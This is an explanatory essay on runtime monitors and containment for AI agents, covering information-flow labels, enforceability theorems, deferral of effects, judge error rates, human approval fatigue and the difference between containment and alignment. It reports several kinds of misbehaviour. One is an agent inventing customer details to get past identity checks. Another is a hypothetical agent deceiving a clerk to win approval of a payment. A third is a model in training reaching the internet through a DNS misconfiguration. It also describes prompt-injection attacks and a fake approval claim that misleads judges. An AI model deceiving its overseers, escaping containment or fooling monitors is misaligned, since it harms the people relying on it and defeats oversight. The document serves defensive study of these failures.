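FORGE does not track which words of the email came from which file. It treats each message from a model as dependent on everything in the history the model received. This can add unnecessary arrows to the graph, but they can only cause unnecessary refusals, whereas a missing arrow can let a leak through. For a single agent with one growing history, this works almost like a rule about order, because once the agent has read both files, FORGE refuses every external email, including the thank-you note. The graph is more useful when several agents have separate histories.

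The guarantee that a denied action never executes holds only if mediation is complete and the facts are accurate, including the labels that people give to files. FORGE provides complete mediation only for an agent framework's tool calls and common web libraries.

### How well the labels worked

The developers first tested the email scenario with GPT-4.1-mini. An agent whose only protection was a prompt telling it not to leak data sent top-secret plans to the attacker in all five trials. None of the three configurations with FORGE leaked anything, and all three completed the harmless version of the task every time. A scenario took 7.6 to 11.1 seconds on average with FORGE, compared with 5.3 seconds without it. The test used one attack and five trials per configuration, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would fail.

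In another test, agents that assess drug safety had to register with a supervisor before querying a US government database of drug labels. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. Each agent that FORGE blocked registered and tried again, and all 15 answers were correct in both conditions.

AgentDojo is a harder benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Each configuration went through 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs five times, with GPT-4o as the agent. In the results below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

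| Additional defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model selects the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, no consequential action after untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, rules about where each argument came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The strict label policy would be useless for the invoice agent, because every invoice is untrusted input and the agent could never pay one. The policy about arguments is more practical. It checks whether the user requested the effect and whether the destination has an acceptable origin, so a payment could go ahead if the account number came from the register. However, it prevented about a fifth of the ordinary tasks from being completed. The simple tool filter allowed more tasks to be completed but let through about three times as many attacks, so the choice between them depends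 on how much damage a successful attack would do.

Refusals can also help an agent complete its task. When FORGE enforced an airline's rules in simulated customer service and explained each refusal, the average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. Most of the gain came from GPT-5.2, which rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly. In the retail version of the test, the average rose by only about one point.

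### The limit of a gate that answers at once

Some rules cannot be enforced by any monitor that has to permit or refuse each action when the agent proposes it, even with a better graph or policy language.

The theory distinguishes rules by when a violation becomes certain. Let $P$ be the set of runs that a rule permits, where a run is an infinite sequence of actions. $P$ is a *safety property* if every run outside it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

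$$x \notin P \implies \exists n\ \forall y : x_{\le n}\,y \notin P$$

Here $x_{\le n}$ is the first $n$ actions of the run $x$, and $y$ is any continuation. "Never pay more than €25,000 in a day" is a safety property, because a run breaks it at a definite point, the payment that takes the day's total over the limit. The rule about tainted emails is also a safety property. The definition covers only rules that a single run can break, so it excludes rules that compare runs.

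Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that execution monitors, which watch a program and stop it when it is about to break a rule, can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor bases its decisions on what the program has done so far, so it cannot prevent a violation that never becomes certain during the run.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) adapts this result to agents whose actions are irreversible and contain data of any size, such as account numbers. He defines a *gate* as a monitor that decides on each proposed action before it takes effect, using the history of earlier effects. A gate enforces a rule if it is sound, meaning that no sequence of proposals leads to a violation, and transparent, meaning that it never alters a run that complies with the rule. Without the transparency requirement, a gate could satisfy almost any rule about payments by refusing every payment.

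Ray's Theorem 1 says that for any rule $P$ that permits at least one run,

$$P \text{ is enforceable by a } (\mathcal{T};\Pi)\text{-gate} \iff P \text{ is a safety property and } \text{Good}(P) \in \text{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi]$$

$\text{Good}(P)$ is the set of finite histories that have not yet broken the rule beyond repair. $\text{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi]$ contains whatever a *register automaton* can recognise, which is a simple machine with a finite number of states and a few stored values and counters, such as a counter for each supplier's total today. $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tests the machine can apply to data, and $\Pi$ is a fixed set of yes-or-no facts it receives from outside, such as whether the user has revoked access. The theorem assumes these facts are correct. Ray gives separate, statistical results for facts that a fallible classifier must judge.

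One direction of the proof is by construction. If the machine can recognise good histories, the gate runs it alongside the agent and refuses exactly those actions that would lead to a bad history.

For the other direction, suppose $P$ is not a safety property. Then some run $x$ breaks the rule, although every finite beginning of $x$ can be continued into a permitted run. Whenever the agent proposes the next action of $x$, the history and the proposed action are the same as in one of those permitted runs. Transparency requires the gate to allow the action in the permitted run, so it must also allow it in $x$. This holds at every step, so the gate allows all of $x$, which contradicts soundness.

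Ray's counterexample is a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If the gate refuses the invoice agent's proposed payment to the merchant, it interferes with a run in which the confirmation would have arrived. If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the run breaks the rule and the money has already gone. Ray shows that neither letting the gate substitute another action nor letting it decide at random enlarges the set of enforceable rules.

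A deadline makes the rule easier to check but not to enforce. "A confirmation must follow within a day" is violated at a definite time, but a gate can't stop the deadline from passing. The company would be better off requiring proof of delivery before each payment, or refusing a second payment to a supplier while the first is unconfirmed. Both rules are safety properties, and the second limits the loss to one payment per supplier.

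Ray also proves that if a policy language has a test for zero and two counters that can go up and down, no program can always decide in advance whether a policy would ever refuse anything. A program can decide this for a narrower language, in which counters only rise and are compared only with fixed numbers. That language can still express payment caps and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.

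### Interventions other than allow and refuse

In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described a stronger kind of monitor, the *edit automaton*, which can hold back an action and release it later. For the confirmation rule, it would keep the payment in a buffer until the confirmation arrived and then release both. As Ray notes, this assumes that actions can wait. It would work if the warehouse confirmed that the paper had arrived, but not if the confirmation had to come from the bank, because the bank can't confirm a payment it has never received.

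Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes six interventions to supplement allow and refuse. The examples here apply them to the invoice agent:

| Intervention | What the monitor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent until a question is settled | The agent waits while the monitor rechecks its authority |
| Escalate | Passes the decision to a person or a system with more authority | The clerk decides on the €18,400 payment |
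| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | After reading the contracts, it may email only colleagues |
| Modify | Rewrites the action before it takes effect | The monitor removes a price list from an attachment |
| Defer | Holds the action until a condition is met or a deadline passes | The payment waits for a delivery note until Friday |
| Roll back | Returns to an earlier state and compensates for what has happened | The monitor cancels a purchase order |

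Plain refusal is not on the list because Tallam treats it as a pause that never ends. She argues that the six cover every intervention a company would need, but offers no proof. Pause and defer also overlap a lot. Modifying an action is the kind of substitution that Ray found does not let a monitor enforce any more rules, though it may save useful work that a refusal would lose. Pausing, escalating and deferring are closer to what an edit automaton does, because they delay the action's effect.

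Tallam also distinguishes *mediation*, where a monitor observes a step and evaluates the policy, from *enforcement*, where it changes what happens. The company never wants to block the agent from reading a contract, but the monitor must still record that step so that it can apply the policy when the agent writes to the merchant. A history-dependent policy therefore requires a monitor at many points where it will never intervene. Tallam lists seven, from the formation of a plan to the sealing of the record. She has measured only the core of the policy engine, which decides in a few microseconds, and has not tested the architecture with a live agent.

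### Acting on a copy and deciding later

In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) implement delay in Kairos, a monitor for coding agents. Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine and checks file operations and network requests as they leave the machine. It can release, refuse or defer each effect. The agent keeps working while an effect is deferred, so the monitor can use the agent's later actions as evidence, which it could not do if it simply paused the agent.

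In their example, an agent is setting up a software project and reads an outsider's guide. The guide tells it to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many honest projects use such hooks, so refusing them all would disrupt legitimate work. Kairos handles the installation as follows:

1. The policy has no rule against the hook, but its content comes from an untrusted source, so Kairos defers the decision.
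2. It writes the hook to a copy of the project that only the agent can access. The real project stays unchanged.
3. The agent continues with the copy and saves a version of the code, which runs the hook.
4. The hook tries to send the user's private key to an outside server. The policy refuses this request.
5. A separate decision-maker, which can be a person or another language model, reviews the deferred effect together with what followed and discards the hook.

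If the hook had been harmless, Kairos would have merged the copy into the real project. When Kairos discards an effect, it has to tell the agent it did so, because it can't erase the agent's memory that the action succeeded.

Most effects never reach the decision-maker. Kairos refuses an effect that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source and the data is cleared for the destination. It defers the rest to the decision-maker, which can release them but can't override a refusal.

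Kairos traces the origin of data by comparing values at the boundary, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalisation. An account number would therefore count as trusted if it came from the register, but not if it appeared only in an email. This method needs no access to the agent's internals, but it fails if the agent disguises a value. If the invoice agent wrote the rival's price in words, Kairos wouldn't detect that it was sensitive. FORGE's labels would still cover that email, but they would also cover harmless ones.

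### What the delay gained and what it cost

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defence. With CaMeL, a stricter design that fixes the agent's program before the agent reads untrusted data, only 0.2% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 38.0% of the tasks. FORGE's results on the same benchmark are not directly comparable because its developers used a different model and attack.

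The delay interfered more with open-ended tasks. The attack success rate fell from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without the defence. Later steps often needed an effect that Kairos was still holding. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, and tasks that continued past two or more kept 62%. When an attacker rewrote its instructions over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

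Kairos added moderate computing overhead. It used 17.7% more tokens on ordinary runs and 33.6% more under attack, and all the extra tokens went to the model that decided on deferred effects. The virtual machine's checks added about two milliseconds to each file operation and about one millisecond to each network request.

In a version that refused everything it would otherwise have deferred, attack success stayed about the same, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell to 42.7%. Hempel and colleagues attribute the difference to the combination of deferral and the decision-maker. But the test removed both at once, so it doesn't show how much came from waiting. A version that consulted the same model immediately might have done nearly as well.

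The benchmarks could not really settle this because, according to Hempel and colleagues, none of them includes an attack made up of steps that are each legitimate, which is the case deferral is meant for. The tools in these benchmarks are simulated, so an adapter passed their calls to Kairos and the virtual machine took no part in the security tests. The figures therefore measure the policy and the decision-maker. Each configuration ran only once.

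### Effects that cannot be staged

Kairos can stage changes to files because it controls both the copy and the original. If the invoice agent saved a payment file to the shared folder at noon, Kairos could keep the file from the banking software while deciding whether to allow the change, as long as it decided before the evening upload.

Other people's systems have no such copy. Kairos can hold a request that would change something in them, such as a direct payment, and give the agent a stand-in reply. This works only until the agent needs the real reply. If the agent needs the bank's reference number for its next message, for example, Kairos has to decide on the request then, because the stand-in doesn't contain the number. The prototype can also keep only one group of held effects open at a time, so another effect that needs holding forces an earlier decision.

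Kairos can't hold requests that fetch information, because the agent needs the answer to continue. These requests can leak data, since a web address can contain a stolen price or password, and the server receives it as soon as the request arrives. Kairos must therefore decide whether to allow each one before sending it, using only the evidence available at that moment. It also does not hold the agent's replies to its own user.

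Compensating for an action afterwards works in some of the remaining cases. A supplier may agree to return a mistaken payment, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a rival's prices to the merchant. Tallam proposes that the company classify actions in advance as fully, partly or not at all reversible, and require explicit authorisation for the irreversible ones. Even a reversible action can become hard to undo if another agent has already used its result, for example by spending a refund.

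## Rules that turn on meaning or purpose

A monitor can look up whether a payment exceeds €25,000, whether the account is in the supplier register and whether it is past 17:00. Other rules depend on judgements, such as whether an email to the paper merchant gives away a rival's prices or whether a mailbox search serves the purpose the clerk had in mind. A person or a system has to estimate those answers because the monitor can't look them up.

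Many rules involve both fact and judgement. One of Ray's examples is an assistant that must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Whether the recipient is on the list is a matter of fact, but deciding whether the message contains personal data takes judgement, because a phrase such as "the woman who runs the bakery opposite the station" may identify somebody as effectively as a phone number does.

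The company can give such questions to a classifier (a program trained on labelled examples), a language model or a person. All three make mistakes, so the company loses the guarantee in Ray's theorem about gates, that no sequence of proposals leads to a violation provided the facts are correct. At best, it can know how often violations get through, and only if future violations resemble the ones it tested. It therefore makes sense to split each rule, check the facts exactly and leave the judge only what needs judgement.

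### Misses and false blocks

A judge typically scores each action by how likely it is to break the rule, and the monitor blocks actions that score at or above a threshold. A *miss* is a violation that the monitor allows, and a *false block* is a legitimate action that it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks.

Ray's Theorem 2 describes the best possible trade-off. Let $I$ be the information available to the judge, and let $\beta$ be the largest share of violations that the company will tolerate missing. Among all rules that use only $I$ and stay within $\beta$, let $\text{roc}_I(\beta)$ be the smallest share of legitimate actions that any of them blocks. The theorem states that the minimum rate of false blocks is

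$$B^{\star}_I(\beta) = \text{roc}_I(\beta)$$

This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. The best rule calculates how much more probable the information would be if the action were a violation than if it were legitimate, and blocks the actions with the highest ratios. As $\beta$ varies, the results trace out a frontier that no combination of judges or cleverer prompt can get below with the same information. More information can lower the frontier and never raises it, but a particular model with a particular prompt may do worse with the extra information.

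Suppose the invoice agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are violations, and a judge catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate actions. On average, it stops

$$0.95 \times 10 = 9.5 \text{ violations} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.02 \times 9{,}990 \approx 200 \text{ legitimate actions.}$$

Only about one in 22 blocked actions is therefore a real violation, even though both error rates look small. Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If the judge's errors were independent, an attacker who got the agent to propose ten violating actions would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through, since $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$.

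Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a deployed judge. In auto mode, a language model approves or blocks actions that simple rules have not already cleared. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, and a slower stage reconsiders the actions it flags. The last two columns below apply the measured rates to the 10,000 actions in the example.

| | False blocks | Misses | Violations stopped, of 10 | Legitimate actions stopped, of 9,990 |
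|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 9.3 | 849 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 8.3 | 40 |

The second stage misses about one more violation but causes some 800 fewer interruptions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a violation would do. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Adding them made it worse at catching overstepping.

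### The test of 23 judges

Ray compared 23 judges, including open models, commercial models and dedicated safety classifiers, on 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals, which counted as violations. He measured each judge by the probability that it scored a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen legitimate request. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The judges ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models were not consistently better.

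He then tried to set thresholds that would keep misses below a chosen rate $\delta$. With $n$ known violations, the method takes the $\lfloor (n+1)\delta \rfloor$-th lowest of their scores as the threshold. Each trial used half of the violations, 17 or 18, to set the threshold. For a target of 5%, the formula gives at most $19 \times 0.05 = 0.95$, which rounds down to zero. There is no zeroth score, so for all 23 judges the only threshold that met the target was one that blocked everything.

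The cause was too few examples, not poor judges. A 5% target requires at least 19 known violations, and a company with one violation per thousand actions would have to examine about 19,000 actions to find them. More examples would not solve everything. At a 10% target, the model Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests.

The judges received instructions without any history, so these figures don't predict how they would do on real tool calls. The history can matter a lot, because the same payment may be proper if the clerk requested it and improper if the request came from an attachment. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical calls in which only the source of the instruction differed. A 7-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorised version higher in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest.

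The text a judge reads can also mislead it. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges he tested. The other three, two of them Claude models, showed no clear change. A threshold set on honest examples therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who writes text to mislead the judge. The daily payment limit doesn't have this weakness, because the monitor adds up amounts and ignores claims about them.

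### What the agent does after a refusal

Theorem 2 assumes that the monitor's decisions don't affect which actions come next. In practice, an agent that receives a refusal tries something else. Ray gives an example in which two systems have identical judges and behave the same way when nothing blocks them. After a refusal, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. The two look the same in recordings of unblocked runs, so a judge's scores on such recordings may be a poor guide to how the whole system will perform.

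He therefore also ran an agent with a judge in the loop, on 949 attacked runs of AgentDojo for each condition:

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter model, lenient threshold | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter model, strict threshold | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The strict judge prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent did. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a judge, the strict judge cut the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient judge's effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

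In a further 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict judge and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lenient judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a judge as evidence that a refusal can lead an agent to take a different harmful action. That is plausible, but some of these successes may be due to chance, because results also varied between experiments without a judge. The unprotected agent fell for 45 attacks on these tasks in the first experiment and 38 in the second.

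### Rules that only a pair of runs can break

Judging each run on its own, even perfectly, is not enough for some rules about purpose. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that has to schedule a team meeting. It may tell others when its user is free or busy, but what it discloses must not depend on why the user is busy.

Suppose the assistant offers ten o'clock when a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and eleven o'clock when the same slot holds a confidential job interview. Both times are free in both cases. Someone who knows this pattern could learn about the interview from the time offered, even though each message is harmless alone and reading the calendar is part of the assistant's task.

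The rule compares two runs, $t$ and $t'$:

$$\text{low}(t) = \text{low}(t') \land D(\text{hi}(t)) = D(\text{hi}(t')) \implies \alpha(\text{obs}(t)) = \alpha(\text{obs}(t'))$$

$\text{low}$ is the request and other ordinary inputs, and $\text{hi}$ is the sensitive context, here the full calendar. $D$ extracts the part the purpose allows the assistant to use, which is whether each slot is free. $\text{obs}$ is what the assistant discloses, and $\alpha$ keeps the features that matter to the policy, such as the times offered, and discards differences in wording. If two runs have the same request and the same free slots, they must disclose the same thing.

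Theorem 3 in the paper states that a monitor that sees one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm, detects no violation of this rule. The proof has three steps:

1. A run compared with itself always satisfies the rule, because it discloses the same thing as itself.
2. Every run is therefore compliant when taken alone, so an alarm about any single run is a false alarm.
3. A monitor that never raises a false alarm can never raise an alarm at all.

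This holds however capable the monitor is, because the missing evidence is in another run. The result is narrower than it may sound. The rule forbids nothing in any single run, so the theorem follows almost directly from the definition. A company that accepts some false alarms can still detect violations. For example, the company could stop the assistant from proposing any time once it has read the reasons for appointments, much as a strict label policy stops every email after an agent has read the supplier contracts.

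Instead of accepting false alarms, an organisation can compare runs while the agent is working or audit it beforehand. An auditor could run the assistant on invented calendars that differ only in the reasons and compare the offers. One pair may not show whether the assistant leaks the reasons, because an assistant that picks free slots at random will also offer different times without leaking anything. In that case, the auditor needs many runs and a statistical test. Pandey and colleagues show that no finite number of runs gives certainty for every possible agent.

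If the part of the assistant that writes the offer receives only the free and busy times, the offer can't depend on the reasons, which prevents the problem. This may require an extra run of the model and lose whatever help the reasons would have given, but it seems the better choice for arranging a meeting.

Pandey and colleagues also had nine language models judge such cases. There were ten scenarios with three repetitions each:

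- When the models saw one action at a time, eight of them never blocked anything in the 30 violating cases. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in three, and it also blocked something in one of 30 harmless cases.
- All nine blocked an obvious violation, forwarding data to an outsider, every time.
- When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the violation in all 30 cases and Llama-4-Maverick in 17.

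The models could therefore recognise the problem once they had the evidence. However, the reported results for pairs include only violations, so they don't show how often the models would flag a harmless pair. Somebody must also define $D$ and $\alpha$, which takes judgement. In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers first found an apparent leak, but their software had counted a word that happened to differ when the agent had offered identical times. With the right $\alpha$, they found no leak in 80 trials, which puts the rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence.

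### A consent rule that one run can reveal

A rule that seems to depend on meaning can sometimes be checked with a running total. In another of their experiments, an agent based on Qwen3-30B handled a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure. Each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but together they could exceed the limit. Without a guard, the agent broke the rule in 22 of 60 runs.

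A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose made no measurable difference, with 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that added up what the agent had disclosed and refused anything over the limit eliminated the violations and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. It worked because all the evidence was in one run and the limit was explicit. This is the same kind of check as the invoice agent's daily limit, and it wouldn't help with the scheduling assistant's choice of time. A second agent, based on Gemma-4, never broke the consent rule even without a guard.

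### Human approval as a fallible check

A company might send every doubtful action to a person. The clerk who approves the €18,400 payment is then also a judge, who will miss some violations and block some legitimate actions. The clerk's error rate depends on what the clerk sees and how many requests the clerk has already reviewed.

Many approval prompts don't contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Prompts typically showed a command, such as `python3 setup.py`, but not its effect on the files.

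The clerk reviewing the machinery payment needs to see the payee, account, amount and invoice, and to know whether the account matches the register and whether the money could be recovered. The monitor should produce this display from the canonical action. If the agent writes the summary, a planted instruction can make it describe a bad payment as harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites researchers at Google DeepMind who anticipate such attacks, as well as attacks that wear reviewers down with requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human review helps only if the person can "independently see into the loop".

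As in EBL-Core, the approval should cover only the exact action shown to the clerk. If the clerk changes the amount before approving, the monitor has to check the edited action as a new one.

Even a good display fails if nobody reads it. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency of people who have seen many requests to approve new ones without examining them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

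The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

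The testers may have been less careful because they were not protecting their own files. Anthropic also doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

People did better in a smaller randomised study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who reviewed actions as the agent worked approved 40.3% of the prompts for actions that went beyond the task. In the initial sample of 94 people, permission rules that participants wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than ordinary review. The two studies are too different to combine into one rate for human reviewers, but neither supports treating approval as a reliable last defence.

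Suppose the monitor in the earlier example sends the 209 flagged actions, out of 10,000, to the clerk instead of blocking them. If the clerk refused 13.6% of the 9.5 violations among them, as the testers did, the clerk would stop about one, and the rest would go through with a record of human approval. An accounts clerk may well be more careful with payments than a paid tester with commands. But adding a person can still make a system less safe than blocking every action the judge flags.

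*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar point with a model of a reviewer whose attention declines. A guard that sends the reviewer five requests can give better protection than one that sends three hundred, because the reviewer still reads all five. This result comes from the model, not from an experiment with people.

A company can require approval only for large or irreversible actions, or ask people to review a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently read plans more closely, though many rejections may concern the plan's quality rather than its safety. Approving a plan can't replace checking the actions, since the agent may depart from the plan.

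### What enforcement costs in completed tasks

Blocking an unsafe action doesn't complete the user's task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls this problem the *verifier tax*. In the study it cites, a verifier blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. The survey attributes this to agents finding other unsafe routes. It gives the finding its lowest certainty rating because the evidence is a single unreplicated study.

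That study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), tested two small open models on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Without a verifier, each tool call ran immediately. With one, the same model first planned the step, proposed a call, and then checked the proposal against the company's rules. Each cell below gives the result without the verifier and then with it.

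| Model and setting | All completed tasks | Completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

Safe completion was close to zero even without the verifier, so the verifier didn't cause the low rate. It also barely changed overall completion. The measured drawback was that it used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, partly for the added planning step.

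The 94% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. The paper describes it both as a share of runs and as a share of forbidden proposals. It applies to GPT-OSS-20B in the simulated shop, where nearly all completed tasks still broke a rule. The most likely explanation is that the verifier failed to recognise the most common violation, in which agents invented customer details to get past an identity check. In one run, a customer hesitated to give personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with a made-up postcode, and the shop accepted it.

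Refusals seem to have reduced success only slightly. Runs with a refusal and no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no refusal or other error. Sah and colleagues emphasise that agents rarely recovered after a refusal, but these models rarely succeeded at all. The verifier was also weaker than a reference monitor, because after three refusals in a row it let the last proposal through. This happened in only 28 runs and hardly affected the results.

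Results with other agents are mixed. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured enforcement gates on a successor to this benchmark and found no significant effect. FORGE's refusals, which came with explanations, raised the success of stronger models in simulated airline service, while Ray's strict judge cut completion by more than a quarter. A monitor's effect on task success seems to depend on how much legitimate work it blocks and whether the agent can use a refusal.

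Sah and colleagues propose a program to catch the invented customers by rejecting any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. They have not built it, and it would also need to accept identifiers that the customer supplies, but it would replace a judgement with a lookup. The invoice monitor already does a similar lookup when it compares the account on a payment with the supplier register.

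## Containment and alignment are different properties

A reference monitor can use a lookup to catch an invented customer without knowing why the model invented one. Most of its checks work this way, limiting what the agent can do without changing the model.

*Containment* is a property of the system around the model, where components such as the monitor, the network rules and the proxy that holds the credentials limit the agent's effects. *Alignment* is a property of the model and describes how closely its dispositions match what its developers or users intend. A disposition here means a tendency to produce certain outputs in certain circumstances, whether or not the model has wishes or feelings.

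Containment and alignment can each change while the other stays the same. If the company gives the invoice agent a newer model but leaves the tools, policy and network alone, the limits on the agent stay the same, though the new model may be more or less likely to push against them. If a developer moves the old model to a computer where the clerk is logged in to the bank, the model's dispositions stay the same but the containment is gone.

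Containment and alignment can also offer different levels of assurance. Moon and Varshney rank safety guarantees by how much they cover. An *empirical* guarantee covers tested cases, a *distributional* one covers cases drawn from a stated distribution, and a *universal* one covers every action the model could emit. They place alignment training at the distributional level at best, because it depends on learned behaviour that nobody can formally verify. A verified software layer around the model can reach the universal level. But they rate ordinary sandboxes as only empirical, the same as adversarial testing of a model, so containment has the stronger guarantee only where somebody has formally verified it.

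### Four invoice agents

Crossing the two properties gives four versions of the invoice agent:

| | Contained | Not contained |
|---|---|---|
| Well-disposed | It pays the right invoices, and the monitor refuses the payment if it misreads an account number | It usually pays the right invoices, but a misread account number can send the money to a stranger |
| Ill-disposed | It cannot pay a stranger or exceed the daily limit, but it can misuse the payments and messages it is allowed | It can empty the account |

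The well-disposed agent still needs containment because good dispositions don't prevent mistakes. In late 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its capabilities far exceeded what people can understand. That is a prediction about future systems, but the invoice agent can lose €4,200 through a mistake without having such advanced capabilities.

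The misaligned but contained agent is the hardest to judge. Suppose the machinery supplier sends a €12,000 invoice for a machine that has not arrived. The agent asks the clerk to approve the payment, falsely claiming that the warehouse has confirmed delivery and that a late fee applies from tomorrow. The supplier is in the register, the account matches, the day's total stays under the limit, and the clerk approves, so the monitor issues a grant. The company pays for a machine it may never receive.

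The monitor made no error here, because the payment was permitted and the harm came from the reason the agent gave for it. The same agent could pay one supplier early and let another's discount lapse, using only permitted payments. It could also leave an invoice unpaid, since a monitor that only allows or refuses actions can't make an agent take one.

### An argument that leaves out the model

The case for containment rests on a short argument with three premises:

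1. Every effect of the agent passes through the monitor.
2. The monitor refuses every action that the policy forbids.
3. The policy forbids every action that would cause the harm.

The agent therefore does not cause the harm, whatever its model is disposed to do. Any action that would cause the harm has to pass through the monitor, the policy forbids that action, and the monitor refuses whatever the policy forbids. This argument assumes nothing about the model's dispositions, and the soundness theorem that Moon and Varshney checked in Dafny is a precise version of it. They compare such a safeguard to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control is lost.

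The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. All three are open to serious objections.

**Mediation.** Nobody can be sure they have found every path, and an agent may find one that its developers missed. The Hugging Face incident is one example. Another came two months later, on 20 September 2026, when an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

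Defenders of containment can reply that such a gap is an ordinary engineering fault. Once somebody closes it, no model can use it, aligned or not. People can also search for gaps before an agent finds them. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from (*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI, 2026).

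This reply is right about whether a gap exists but not about how much the gap matters. A model inclined to stay within its task might have left the DNS fault alone for years, while one that searches for a way out will find the fault sooner, especially if it is more capable. The conclusion therefore follows from the premises without any assumption about alignment, but how confident people can be that mediation is complete depends partly on the model they tested it with.

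The monitor may contain bugs that an agent can exploit. Isolating the monitor and proving it correct are good defences when its rules concern accounts and amounts. They are not enough for rules that require judgement, because even a correctly built monitor then depends on a fallible judge.

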